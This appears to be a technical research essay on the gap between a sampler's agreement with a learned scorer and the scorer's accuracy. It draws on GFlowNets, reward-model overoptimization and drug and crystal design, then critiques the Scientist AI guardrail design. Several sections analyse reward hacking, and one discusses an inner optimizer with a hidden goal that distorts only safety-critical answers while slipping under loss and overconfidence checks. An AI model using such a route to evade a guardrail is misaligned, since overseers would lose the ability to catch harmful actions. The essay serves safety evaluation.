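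Using a fresh scorer requires a second training run, preferably on separate data, which leaves less data for each scorer. The fresh scorer also has errors of its own, so the residuals would have a standard deviation of 0.3 even if the sampler matched the true posterior. The tester must also train the fresh scorer without the old sampler, using MCMC or labelled pairs. If a second grammar were trained on trees from a sampler that had lost the right branch, its training data would contain almost no trees like C or D, and it would give such trees almost zero probability, as the first grammar does.

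## Agreement with the scorer compared with accuracy about the world

A scorer can be wrong even if it is trained separately and then frozen. If the sampler matches the scorer's posterior perfectly, the sampler's entire error is the distance between that posterior and the true one, and no balance residual measures that distance.

### Why a scorer's error leaves no residual

We can write the scorer's output as the true score times an error factor g, which may differ from one hypothesis to the next:

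R(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) × g(h)

If a sampler follows the scorer perfectly, its forward flow equals the backward flow, R(h) × P_B(τ | h), on every path τ to h. Here g(h) is the ratio of R(h) to the true score. Both flows contain g(h), so it cancels, and the residual is log 1 = 0 whatever g is. If a tester could replace R(h) with the true score and leave the sampler unchanged, the residual would be log g(h).

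Suppose the correct scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, but the scorer gives D a 7 instead of a 1. The total becomes 16 and the right junction carries 9 litres. The path to D carries 16 × 9/16 × 7/9 = 7 litres, which equals the reward, so the residual is zero, as it is for A, B and C. But D makes up 44 percent of the samples instead of 10 percent, and the total variation distance from the true posterior is 0.34. If the residual for D were computed with its true score, it would be log 7, or 1.95.

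The proof allows any positive g, so the residuals can be zero for any distribution that gives every hypothesis some probability. Free terminal flows left the sampler equally unconstrained, but a tester could expose that error by putting the reward back into the equation. That test can't expose the error here because the reward itself is wrong. A badly chosen prior has the same effect, since g can also describe an error in the prior.

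Small scoring errors can become large as data accumulate. If the observations are independent given the hypothesis, the log-likelihood of a dataset is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its observations. A scorer that overrates D by 0.01 log units per observation overrates it by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 observations.

### Faithful sampling favours overrated hypotheses

The frozen scorer whose sampler favoured hypotheses overrated by a factor of 2.7 is one case of a general rule. Let e = log g(h) be the error in a hypothesis's log-score. Suppose that across draws from the true posterior, e is normal with mean 0 and variance s², and is independent of the true score. Half the draws are then overrated and half underrated. The distribution changes when the scorer's posterior replaces the true one:

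1. Under the true posterior, an error of e has a density proportional to exp(−e²/2s²).
2. The sampler draws each hypothesis in proportion to its true score times exp(e), so the density becomes proportional to exp(−e²/2s² + e).
3. Completing the square turns the exponent into −(e − s²)²/2s² + s²/2. The last term is the same for every hypothesis and disappears when we normalize.

The result is a normal distribution with the same variance but a mean of s². The table shows the consequences when there are many hypotheses.

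| Standard deviation s | Typical overrating | Share of samples overrated | TV from true posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | factor of 1.09 | 62% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | factor of 1.3 | 69% | 0.20 |
| 1 | factor of 2.7 | 84% | 0.38 |
| 2 | factor of 55 | 98% | 0.68 |

The scorer's errors probably vary in size across hypotheses. The total weight of a group of hypotheses grows by a factor of exp(s²/2), so the sampler spends too much time where the scorer is least reliable. Suppose a group of unfamiliar hypotheses should have 10 percent of the probability and has s = 2, while the rest have s = 0.3. The unfamiliar group then gets 44 percent, even though the scorer is as likely to underrate each of its members as to overrate it.

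Picking the highest-scoring hypothesis usually makes the bias worse. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the best of K candidates is overrated by (1 − r) × σ × κ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, r is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K standard normal variables. If the true log-scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 hypotheses is overrated by 1.8 log units and the best of a million by 3.4. A hypothesis drawn in proportion to its score is overrated by 1 log unit on average, even in a space of many millions.

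An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how much a learned reward can differ from true value. A generator produces two ordinary outputs 49 percent of the time each and a third output 2 percent of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two ordinary outputs correctly but rates the worst output highest, so an optimizer would always choose that one. Sampling in proportion to frequency times reward would raise its share only from 2 to 2.3 percent.

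Softer selection doesn't remove the problem. In tests on robot-control models, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared taking the highest-scoring of 75 candidates with drawing one at random, weighted toward higher scores. Very heavy weighting favored candidates with overestimated scores, while very light weighting made too little use of good scores. No single setting was best for both task completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

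### Evidence from molecules, DNA and crystals

Scientific design problems let researchers measure these errors, because a laboratory experiment or a physics calculation can sometimes check the scorer. *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022) introduced a loop in which a GFlowNet samples sequences in proportion to a reward from a learned proxy. An experiment or simulator then measures a batch of these sequences, and the proxy trains on the enlarged dataset before the next round.

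Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, examined the proxy's errors on a task where laboratory data cover all 65,536 DNA sequences of length 8. They made the task harder by setting every true score below 0.3 to zero and training the proxy on only 1,024 sequences, all similar to one another. The proxy was accurate on those sequences, but its scores correlated much less with the true scores as sequences became less similar to them. A GFlowNet can easily generate sequences unlike the training data, and it uses the proxy's scores for them as its target.

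Kim and colleagues' remedy is to stay near the data. The program masks some letters of a good known sequence, lets the GFlowNet fill them in, and trains on the result. It masks fewer letters where the proxy's uncertainty is high. The method consistently improved the sequences found in DNA, RNA, protein and peptide tasks, but it conflicts with the search for missed modes. As Kim and colleagues point out, the usual exploration methods for GFlowNets assume that the reward is accurate. If it isn't, better exploration also finds more of the scorer's mistakes.

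Researchers often value diverse samples because the proxy may be wrong, and the paper on local search by Kim and colleagues gives this as a reason to measure diversity. Diversity protects against errors in the scores of individual candidates, but it works less well when the proxy scores a whole region too high, because a sampler that follows the proxy accurately then returns many different candidates from that region.

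In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested candidate antibiotics in the laboratory. They trained a network on 10,658 molecules to predict which ones inhibit the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, then used it to guide several searches through 46 billion molecules that suppliers can readily make. They filtered the results for novelty and predicted toxicity, and assayed the molecules that the suppliers managed to synthesize.

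| Source of molecules | Median predicted activity (150 shortlisted) | Potent in the assay |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, graph network | 0.764 | 11 of 38 |
| Reinforcement learning, simpler network | 0.718 | 2 of 41 |
| Screening 21 million random molecules | 0.705 | 2 of 37 |
| Tree search | 0.607 | 0 of 38 |
| Random choice | 0.007 | 0 of 44 |

The predictions carried information, since none of the random molecules worked. But success rates in the top three groups ranged from 5 to 29 percent, even though their predicted scores were close. The low rates don't prove that the scores were too high, because the assay used a stricter potency standard than the training data.

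Swanson and colleagues also adapted a GFlowNet to the task and added a standard formula for ease of synthesis to its reward. It generated 1,152 molecules that passed all the computer filters, over five times as many as either version of their own method. But when they asked suppliers to make molecules from the GFlowNet and another unrestricted generator, the suppliers offered only limited synthesis, at up to 62 times the cost. The formula, which the GFlowNet had satisfied, was a poor guide to what chemists could make.

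A benchmark that shares parts with the scorer can also miss an error. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, rewarded a generator for crystals that were stable, novel and unlike one another. The stability score came from a learned model of atomic energies and a list of known competing materials. The list was supplied by a public benchmark, which counted 13.4 percent of the original generator's crystals as discoveries. Training without safeguards raised the figure to 37.6 percent. More than half of these discoveries were single elements in a new packing, such as magnesium in a different crystal form. Excluding these single-element crystals, the figure would have been about 17 percent.

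After the researchers penalized single elements and ignored stability scores based on too few known materials, the benchmark figure reached 45.5 percent, and almost none of the discoveries were single elements. A quantum-mechanical calculation agreed with the learned energies on 63 of 67 crystals. That calculation tests for errors in the energies. It would probably not have exposed the mistake of counting repacked elements as new materials, because their energies really are close to those of the known forms.

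Optimizing against a proxy doesn't always produce obviously implausible results. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes generators that inflate a molecule's docking score, a computer estimate of how well the molecule fits a protein, by adding long, flexible chains. *PMO-Dock* (2026) inspected molecules from several methods and found no such artefacts, but inspection can't show whether a plausible molecule binds to its target.

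### Evidence from learned rewards for language models

The most systematic measurements come from reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then selected answers by proxy score. As selection became stronger, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. When they selected the best of n answers, the large model's average score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original distribution of answers. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

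Given this fall, the table of overrated hypotheses may be too optimistic. It is based on the assumption that errors are normal and independent of the truth. Under that assumption, selection would favour overrated answers, but a higher proxy score would still mean a higher true score on average. Gao and colleagues prove this and conclude that their proxies must have had errors of some other kind.

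In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested both taking the best answer and a method closer to a GFlowNet's target, which weighted 8,192 answers per question by exp(β × proxy score). If the proxy score were a log-likelihood and β were 1, this weighting would be Bayes' rule, with the original distribution of answers as the prior. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the strength of selection at which the true reward peaked. With both methods, the peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

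They also prove a limit on the average gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence from the original distribution, and p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to the question. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the others, so stronger selection soon has no more information about the true rewards to use.

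A Bayesian sampler has no setting that makes it select less strongly, because informative data move the posterior far from the prior whether or not the scorer is good enough. Singling out one theory with a prior probability of 2^−100 takes a KL divergence of 69 nats. In this model, the scorer would need about 10^30 comparisons to support that much selection. Real scorers need far fewer if they can generalize, but the proof rules out generalization by treating each answer's true reward as independent of the others. A scorer of long theories would therefore depend heavily on generalization.

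In these two studies, the "true" reward is itself a network. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used school mathematics problems with known answers and found the same rise and fall in accuracy as the number of candidates grew. Marking down answers unfamiliar to the reward model removed the fall. This helps with errors on unusual candidates, but it can't correct a reward model that is wrong about familiar ones, and it would also mark down a correct but unusual theory.

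### When the simulator is wrong

In simulation-based inference, networks learn from simulated data. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) notes that a network trained to return the posterior, like the one in *JANA*, targets the true posterior only when the simulator and the prior correctly describe the process that generated the observed data. Otherwise the simulator is misspecified, meaning no parameter setting reproduces that process.

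*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) reports that when the model is misspecified, the exact posterior generally concentrates on a "pseudo-true" parameter, the setting closest to reality in KL divergence. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the only hypotheses are 90 percent and 10 percent, with equal priors. Each toss adds 0.44 on average to the log-odds in favour of 90 percent. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the exact posterior gives that hypothesis all but about 10^−19 of the probability. A sampler that reproduced this posterior perfectly would have zero residuals, even though the hypothesis it favoured was wrong.

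Neural networks can also fail less predictably when they extrapolate. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, attribute unreliable posteriors partly to this, because training data from a misspecified simulator include nothing like the real observations. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites evidence that even a moderate mismatch can damage both accuracy and calibration. A separately trained sampler and scorer may extrapolate differently on such data, so disagreement between them can be a warning. Comparing them can't reveal the problem in the coin example, where both networks could be exactly right given a bad set of hypotheses.

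A test on real radio measurements shows the two faults together. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) fitted a four-parameter simulator known to be misspecified, and judged the fit by comparing the simulator's average predicted signal with the observed average. Refining the network's posterior with a slower sampling method made the predictions markedly better. The simulator had not changed, so some of the original error must have come from the inference network.

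### Checks that use outside data

Only information from outside the sampler and scorer can reveal how far the scorer's posterior is from the true one.

**Held-out observations.** A tester can measure how well the scorer predicts data it did not train on. A poor result is strong evidence of a fault, but a good one applies only to hypotheses like those in the test. The scorer in the table, for example, has an average log-error of 0 on draws from the true posterior and is biased only on the sampler's draws. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model is almost perfectly accurate on unlimited historical data, but the option it ranks highest has no real benefit because it lies in the narrow range where the model is wrong. Splitting the data into separate sets for fitting and testing doesn't help.

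In a **posterior predictive check**, the tester draws hypotheses from the sampler, simulates data from each and compares the simulated data with the real data. For the coin, the simulations give about 90 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of 3, so the observed 60 heads reve

als the problem. The result depends on which properties the tester compares. For example, a sequence that strictly alternates heads and tails would pass a check of the fair-coin hypothesis that only counts heads. The check also tests the hypotheses' weights poorly. If both A and D reproduce the observed data well, the sampler can pass whether D gets 10 or 44 percent of the draws.

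**Resolved forecasts.** Wrong weights affect predictions on which the hypotheses disagree. Suppose an event has probability 0.9 if D is true and 0.3 otherwise. The true posterior gives a forecast of 36 percent, and the scorer that gives D a 7 leads to 56 percent. Over many separate problems of this kind, the event would happen 36 percent of the time if the prior is right, and about two dozen outcomes would usually reveal the difference. Many forecasts from a single posterior are much weaker evidence, because they depend on the same unknown hypothesis and tend to succeed or fail together. Forecasts about rare events need far more outcomes, and forecasts on which all the hypotheses agree can't test the weights.

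An experiment on the sampler's own draws tests the scorer where its overestimates matter most. In the design loop for biological sequences, the new measurements also correct the proxy. But a hypothesis that the scorer badly underrates almost never appears among the draws, so the loop may never measure it. Practical limits narrow the test further. Swanson and colleagues shortlisted 747 different molecules, but suppliers listed only 484 as available, and the laboratory tested 196.

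Experiments also have errors. Rojas-Granado, Sánchez-Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotypic AI-based design of cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics*, retested 12 drugs that public databases listed as acting differently on different pancreatic cancer cells, and only 3 behaved as expected. In their own screen of 11,000 molecules, 751 appeared active at first, but a second experiment confirmed only 373 against the cancer cells. Selecting the strongest results of a noisy experiment favors those inflated by error, just as selecting the highest scores does.

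Sometimes a slow computation can give the exact likelihood of a few hypotheses. The tester can then calculate g, up to a constant, for a sample of the sampler's draws and reweight them by 1/g to correct the bias. With normal errors, reweighting reduces 1,000 draws to the equivalent of about 370 at s = 1 and 18 at s = 2. Reweighting also can't restore hypotheses missing from the draws. If the scorer gave C a score of 0.000002 instead of 2, the sampler would produce C about once in four million attempts, and the tester would see nothing wrong in the sampled values of g. If exact likelihoods exist only for small or simple hypotheses, the tester must also assume that the scorer is equally accurate on the others.

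A freshly trained second scorer exposes errors specific to the first and can also measure their size. Suppose each scorer's log-error is the sum of a normal part common to both and an independent normal part with variance u². On draws from the first scorer's posterior, the first scorer's log-score exceeds the second's by an average of u² plus a constant. On draws from the second's posterior, the average difference is −u² plus the same constant. The gap between these two averages is 2u², so it measures the independent errors exactly but does not detect the common ones.

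The second scorer should therefore work on a different principle. *PMO-Dock* compared its docking program, QuickVina, with AutoDock Vina, but QuickVina is a faster version of the same program, so agreement between them is weak evidence. The paper also repeated a noisy calculation, which averages out only random error. *Mitigating Goodhart's law in epitope-conditioned TCR generation using plug-and-play reward designs* uses an ensemble of predictors to design immune receptors. An ensemble can reduce the influence of any one predictor's faults, but it doesn't correct faults in the data they all train on. A physical calculation or an experiment is more likely to have errors that differ from a trained network's.

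For comparisons made during training, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting both the proxy and independent scores, not just their difference. A rising proxy score with a falling independent score is a sign of overoptimization. Not seeing this pattern doesn't prove safety, because an error may be present from the start or may raise the proxy score without changing the real quality.

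### What an exact posterior can get wrong

A system could pass all of these checks because its posterior is exactly right and still give most of the probability to a false hypothesis. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.6 or 0.4, and both are equally likely in advance. After ten tosses, the exact posterior favours the wrong hypothesis 17 percent of the time and is evenly split another 20 percent of the time. After 100 tosses, it favours the wrong hypothesis less than 2 percent of the time.

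With few data, the posterior also depends heavily on the prior. If the prior odds against the correct coin are 100 to 1, ten tosses with six heads improve those odds by a factor of only 2.25. The sampler and scorer use the same prior, so comparing them can't show whether that prior was reasonable. More tosses solve both problems, but only when one of the hypotheses is true.

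## What the Scientist AI proposals expect from consistency

Scientist AI's probabilities are meant to decide, among other things, whether another AI system may carry out a proposed action. Nobody knows the right probability for most such questions, so much of the case for the design depends on how consistent the system's parts are with one another. The three published accounts of the design divide the work between proposing and scoring differently.

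### Who proposes and who scores

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues combine a world model with an inference machine. The world model samples theories, or pieces of them. Each sample lists some statements about the world, whether each is true, and which of them cause which. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories. The proposal lists GFlowNets as one of the methods for training the world model. It also suggests using a GFlowNet objective at run time for a separate task, finding short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of a particular answer.

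LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is developing the system. In its overview, Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts a generator and an estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed safety argument. In that paper, the Explainer proposes statements that may bear on a query, without saying whether they are true. The Predictor gives each statement a probability of being true and also answers the query.

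| Account | Proposes | What it proposes | Assigns probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 proposal | world model | theories, in proportion to their posterior probability | inference machine |
| LawZero's overview | generator | hypotheses and arguments | estimator |
| 2026 safety paper | Explainer | statements, without truth values | Predictor |

Balance residuals apply most directly to the 2025 version, in which the world model has a definite target distribution over theories. The safety paper cites *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* as an early implementation but doesn't commit to GFlowNets.

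### A loop between theories and likelihoods

In the 2025 design, the world model and the inference machine can each learn from the other. The world model's samples provide synthetic training data for the inference machine. A theory usually covers only some aspects of the world, so calculating the likelihood of the data under it means summing over everything the theory doesn't specify. Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine may have to estimate this sum, in which case it would score the same theories that it learns from.

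Suppose the inference machine underestimates a theory's likelihood by a factor of ten because the theory requires long calculations. A world model that exactly matches these scores samples the theory about a tenth as often as it should. The inference machine then receives about a tenth as many examples based on that theory, so it has less opportunity to improve. Every residual is zero throughout despite the error, which can happen whenever a sampler and scorer train together.

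The 2025 proposal predicts a bias against theories that take a lot of computation to use, and describes it largely as an advantage. The equations of quantum physics are of little help in predicting how a large molecule behaves, so the system would come to favour chemical approximations it can calculate with. The designers also expect the bias to count against theories that include computation not needed to explain the data. In a guardrail, however, the bias could be dangerous. If an action causes harm only through a long chain of events, the system may underrate that harm because the chain is hard to calculate.

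Bengio and colleagues also concede that the world model, like any sampler, may miss good theories. To partly address this, they propose giving the system all existing human scientific theories as candidates. Testers could also measure residuals on backward paths from each of these theories, but theories that nobody has proposed would remain untested.

### Provers and verifiers

Fornasiere and colleagues defend the generator's freedom to produce misleading arguments by comparing the two parts to a prover and a verifier in the theory of computation, where a limited but reliable verifier checks the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Suppose a prover claims that 8,051 is not prime and offers the factors 83 and 97. Finding the factors takes some work, but the verifier can confirm the claim by multiplying them, without trusting the prover.

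The analogy explains why the designers concentrate on making the estimator neutral. But multiplication is a fixed procedure that always gives the right answer, while the estimator is a trained network that makes errors. A generator that searches widely for arguments the estimator rates highly will also find arguments that the estimator overrates.

Missing arguments can also make a guardrail fail. If the prover offers no factors, the verifier remains unconvinced, which does no harm. But a guardrail blocks an action only when the estimated harm is high enough. If the generator never proposes the mechanism by which the action would cause harm, the estimate may stay low and the action goes ahead. Designers could instead require a convincing argument that the action is safe, but the guardrail would then block many harmless actions.

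Fornasiere and colleagues also expect explanations to make goals harder to hide, because predictions must go through a causal model written in ordinary language that people can inspect. In the safety paper, this protection covers only some answers, because the Predictor can also answer a query without using the Explainer.

### One source of probabilities

In the safety paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for saving computation, "not an independent source of truth". It can still help to expose errors. Suppose the query is whether a planned repair will make a chemical plant leak toxic gas, and the Predictor's direct answer is 1 percent. The Explainer proposes the statement "the safety valve is stuck". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.1. It gives a leak a probability of 0.5 if the valve is stuck and 0.001 if it isn't. Averaging over the two cases gives

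0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.051.

The same network has given two answers that differ by a factor of five. Training to remove this difference might raise the direct answer or lower the probability that the valve is stuck. Consistency alone doesn't determine which change is right.

If the Explainer had proposed "the foreman is left-handed" instead, the average would again have been 1 percent and the check would have missed the inconsistency. The Explainer therefore selects which probabilities to compare, but the Predictor supplies all of them. If the Predictor followed the rules of probability perfectly, every proposal would lead to the same answer.

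The Explainer and Predictor are much less independent than a separately trained sampler and scorer. They are closer to the case in which one network supplies both the scores and the flows, where agreement can hide potentially any error. How much the Explainer adds depends on how it is trained, which the safety paper leaves largely open. An Explainer trained to find statements that reveal disagreements would be useful for testing the Predictor. If it instead learned to propose statements on which the Predictor's estimates are already consistent, it would make the Predictor look more reliable than it is.

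One requirement limits the Explainer's choice of proposals. The training data record most text as a claim by a source, for example "the manufacturer said in 2025 that the valve cannot stick". Whenever a query involves such a claim, the Explainer must also propose the claimed statement itself, here "the valve cannot stick". The Predictor then has to estimate how likely the statement is to be true, as well as how likely the source was to make it.

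### False premises and valid arguments

The safety paper requires a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answer to every query equals the posterior probability given a chosen prior and a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues list properties the objective must have but don't provide a finished formula.

An objective that rewarded only internal consistency would not meet this requirement. For example, one Predictor might give rain a probability of 0.3, and wet grass a probability of 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. To be consistent, it must give wet grass 0.34 overall and raise the probability of rain to 0.79 after a report that the grass is wet. A second Predictor might start from 0.01 for rain and keep the other two numbers. It must then give wet grass 0.11 overall and rain 0.08 after the report. Both follow every rule of probability, so the objective needs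 the prior and the data to choose between them. A GFlowNet with exact likelihoods gets this information through its reward, but if the Predictor estimates the likelihoods itself, the information has to come from somewhere else.

A common worry about AI explanations is that a network may offer a reassuring rationale that has little to do with its answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that if a rationale doesn't support its conclusion, the stated probabilities must violate a consistency constraint, and the objective penalizes the violation.

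Suppose someone asks whether running a program will leak passwords. The Explainer generates the statement "the program copies the password file to an outside server", and the Predictor assigns it a probability of 0.8. The Predictor also assigns a leak a probability of 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.01 if it is false. Together, these probabilities imply about a 0.72 chance of a leak. If the Predictor still gives a leak a probability of 0.02, that estimate is inconsistent with its other probabilities, as it must be according to the reply.

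But the Predictor could also give the statement about the password file a probability of 0.01. The implied chance of a leak is then 1.9 percent, so the answer of 2 percent follows almost exactly from the premises, even though the premise about the password file is wrong. Checking a rationale for consistency exposes conclusions that don't follow, but it doesn't show whether the premises are true.

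The safety paper's best response to this is what it calls semantic anchoring. The words in a statement also occur in many others, so a false belief has to fit with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. For example, if a file's contents appear in the outgoing traffic, a Predictor that assigns a low probability to the program copying the file must assign a high probability to some other explanation. The false belief becomes harder to maintain as training covers more of these related statements and the data determine whether more of them are true. This response is strongest where there are direct observations, and weaker for an agent's intentions, which the paper classes as unobservable, and for the effects of untried actions.

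### Room for a hidden goal

At the exact minimum of the objective, the system's answers are fully determined. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the system therefore couldn't select an answer to influence the world, but they acknowledged that a trained network only approximates the minimum. A hidden goal could affect answers through the remaining error, so the safety argument depends on how large that error is and which queries it affects.

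The Scientist AI proposals do not expect the design to produce goal-directed behaviour, but they describe ways it might arise in a system that only answers questions. If training rewarded long-term accuracy, the system might score well by making the world more predictable. Some forecasts are also self-fulfilling. A forecast of a 5 percent chance of a bank run might calm the bank's customers, while a forecast of 90 percent might frighten them into causing one. If each forecast brings about the frequency it predicts, both are consistent and would pass a comparison with later outcomes.

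In the safety paper, separate code chooses between such forecasts using criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful one. To remove the incentive to make the world predictable, Bengio and colleagues require consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. Training uses a fixed dataset, and later events can enter only as ordinary observations in a future training run.

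This leaves the possibility of an inner optimizer, a process inside the trained network pursuing a goal that training did not reward. It could provide coherent explanations for most queries and distort only the answers that matter for safety. The safety paper concedes that it only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021: how to make a network's answers reflect what the network has learned. The network may have beliefs in its internal representations that it cannot express in words, and the Explainer would never reveal them.

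For example, a Predictor that always reports what well-informed people believe could give answers that are consistent with one another and unaffected by rephrasing or translation. It would be wrong only where those people are wrong, so to find its errors, a tester would need cases in which a measurement or proof contradicts accepted opinion.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require a full solution to this problem. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their argument has three steps:

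1. Group all possible Predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are initialized at random.
2. Assume that training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band by at most a factor C.
3. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is then at most C × R. The overall probability of obtaining a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R.

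If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof is simple, but in practice no one can compute R or C.

To show why R should be small, the safety paper considers a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 initially healthy users might require 100 wrong safety judgments for each user, or 10,000 in all. If a Predictor had a 1 percent chance of each error and the errors were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

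The errors would be far more likely to occur together if they had a common cause. Suppose one Predictor in a million underrates the harm of gradual psychological influence in general, and this mistake leads it to make all 10,000 errors. The dangerous fraction would then be at least one in a million. The paper's appendix notes a similar possibility, that the estimate weakens if harmful errors lie in directions along which many Predictors with the same loss differ.

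The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, not the true ones. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster but the posterior probability is 1 in 10,000, an ideal Predictor reports the lower figure and may still count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. They also exclude misuse and uncoordinated honest mistakes.

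### A small error in an important place

According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety paper, accuracy and safety reinforce each other. The release also says that the case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee. An example with a GFlowNet sampler shows that a system can be accurate on average and still fail as a guardrail.

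Suppose the scorer's posterior gives a group of hypotheses a combined probability of 0.001, but the sampler gives them 0.0001 and spreads the difference over all the other hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then 0.0009. With the correct normalizing constant, the trajectory balance residual on paths to the group is log 0.1 = −2.3, and its square is 5.3. One in 10,000 of the sampler's paths leads to the group, so these paths add 0.0005 to the mean on-policy loss. A residual of 0.023 on every path would add the same amount.

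By these measures the sampler is excellent. But suppose the group consists of the hypotheses under which a proposed action causes a disaster. The guardrail in the safety paper compares the log-odds of harm with and without the system's output, and withholds the output if the difference reaches a threshold. We can apply the same rule to the action, with a threshold of 1 and a background probability of harm of 0.0001:

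| | Probability of harm with the action | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 0.0011 | 2.4 | block |
| Group underweighted tenfold | 0.0002 | 0.7 | allow |

The safety paper's measure of overconfidence can also miss this kind of error. It counts a failure at level ρ when the Predictor's probability is below ρ/2 and the posterior probability is above ρ, with a matching rule for probabilities near 1. If the Predictor gives 0.0001 where the posterior gives 0.001, this counts as a failure only for ρ between 0.0002 and 0.001, so a tester who set ρ at 0.01 would record no failure. Bengio and colleagues prove that failures become rare at every level under certain assumptions, including that the Predictor converges to the posterior on typical queries. They note that overconfident answers to rare queries can remain after any finite amount of training.

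They also describe the coordinated errors of an inner optimizer as "high-loss" behaviour. Whether the loss is high depends on the weight of the affected queries. The paper requires training to give safety queries a minimum share of the weight but doesn't specify that minimum. Suppose the share is 5 percent, spread evenly over a million safety queries, and the loss is the squared error in log-odds. A plan that needs tenfold underestimates on 10,000 of these queries then adds 0.05 × 0.01 × 5.3, or about 0.003. Harmless errors of 0.05 in the log-odds of every query would add about as much. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares Predictors with similar losses, but a tester can't tell from the loss alone which kind of error a Predictor has.

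### Tests aimed at the queries that matter

The tester therefore has to choose test cases according to the decisions that depend on them. For the underweighted group, the choice makes a large difference to the number of paths required:

| Source of test paths | Share of paths leading to the group | Paths needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Scorer's posterior | 0.001 | 3,000 |
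| Test with a tenth of its paths aimed at the group | 0.1 | 29 |

A tester can aim a test by starting from the harm. For example, the tester assumes that the repair has caused a gas leak, collects possible explanations from engineers, accident reports or a separately trained generator, and measures the residuals on backward paths from these explanations. In this example, every path to the underweighted group would have a residual of about −2.3, which would stand out even in a small test.

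If the scorer underrates the same hypotheses as the sampler, the tester needs cases with known answers instead of a consistency check. Waiting for real outcomes is impractical when the harm is rare, so the tester can use simulated plants with known faults or programs that the tester has sabotaged. These cover only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

To check that the Predictor distinguishes truth from opinion, Bengio and colleagues suggest pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask if something is true or if someone said it. They also suggest checking whether answers stay the same when queries are paraphrased or translated. To test the safety theorem, they suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with nearly equal loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. A further test would measure whether gradients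 or other information available to the optimizer can predict which Predictors are dangerous. If they can, training could concentrate on the dangerous ones by accident, and C might be large.

The safety paper proposes these experiments but reports no results from them. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental study, which tested whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect disturbances to their internal activations. The models could easily tell which sentence had been disturbed. That study is relevant to whether models can recognize that they are being trained, but it doesn't test an Explainer and Predictor together. The page is incomplete, since it omits the safety paper itself. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany, and described Scientist AI as still under development.
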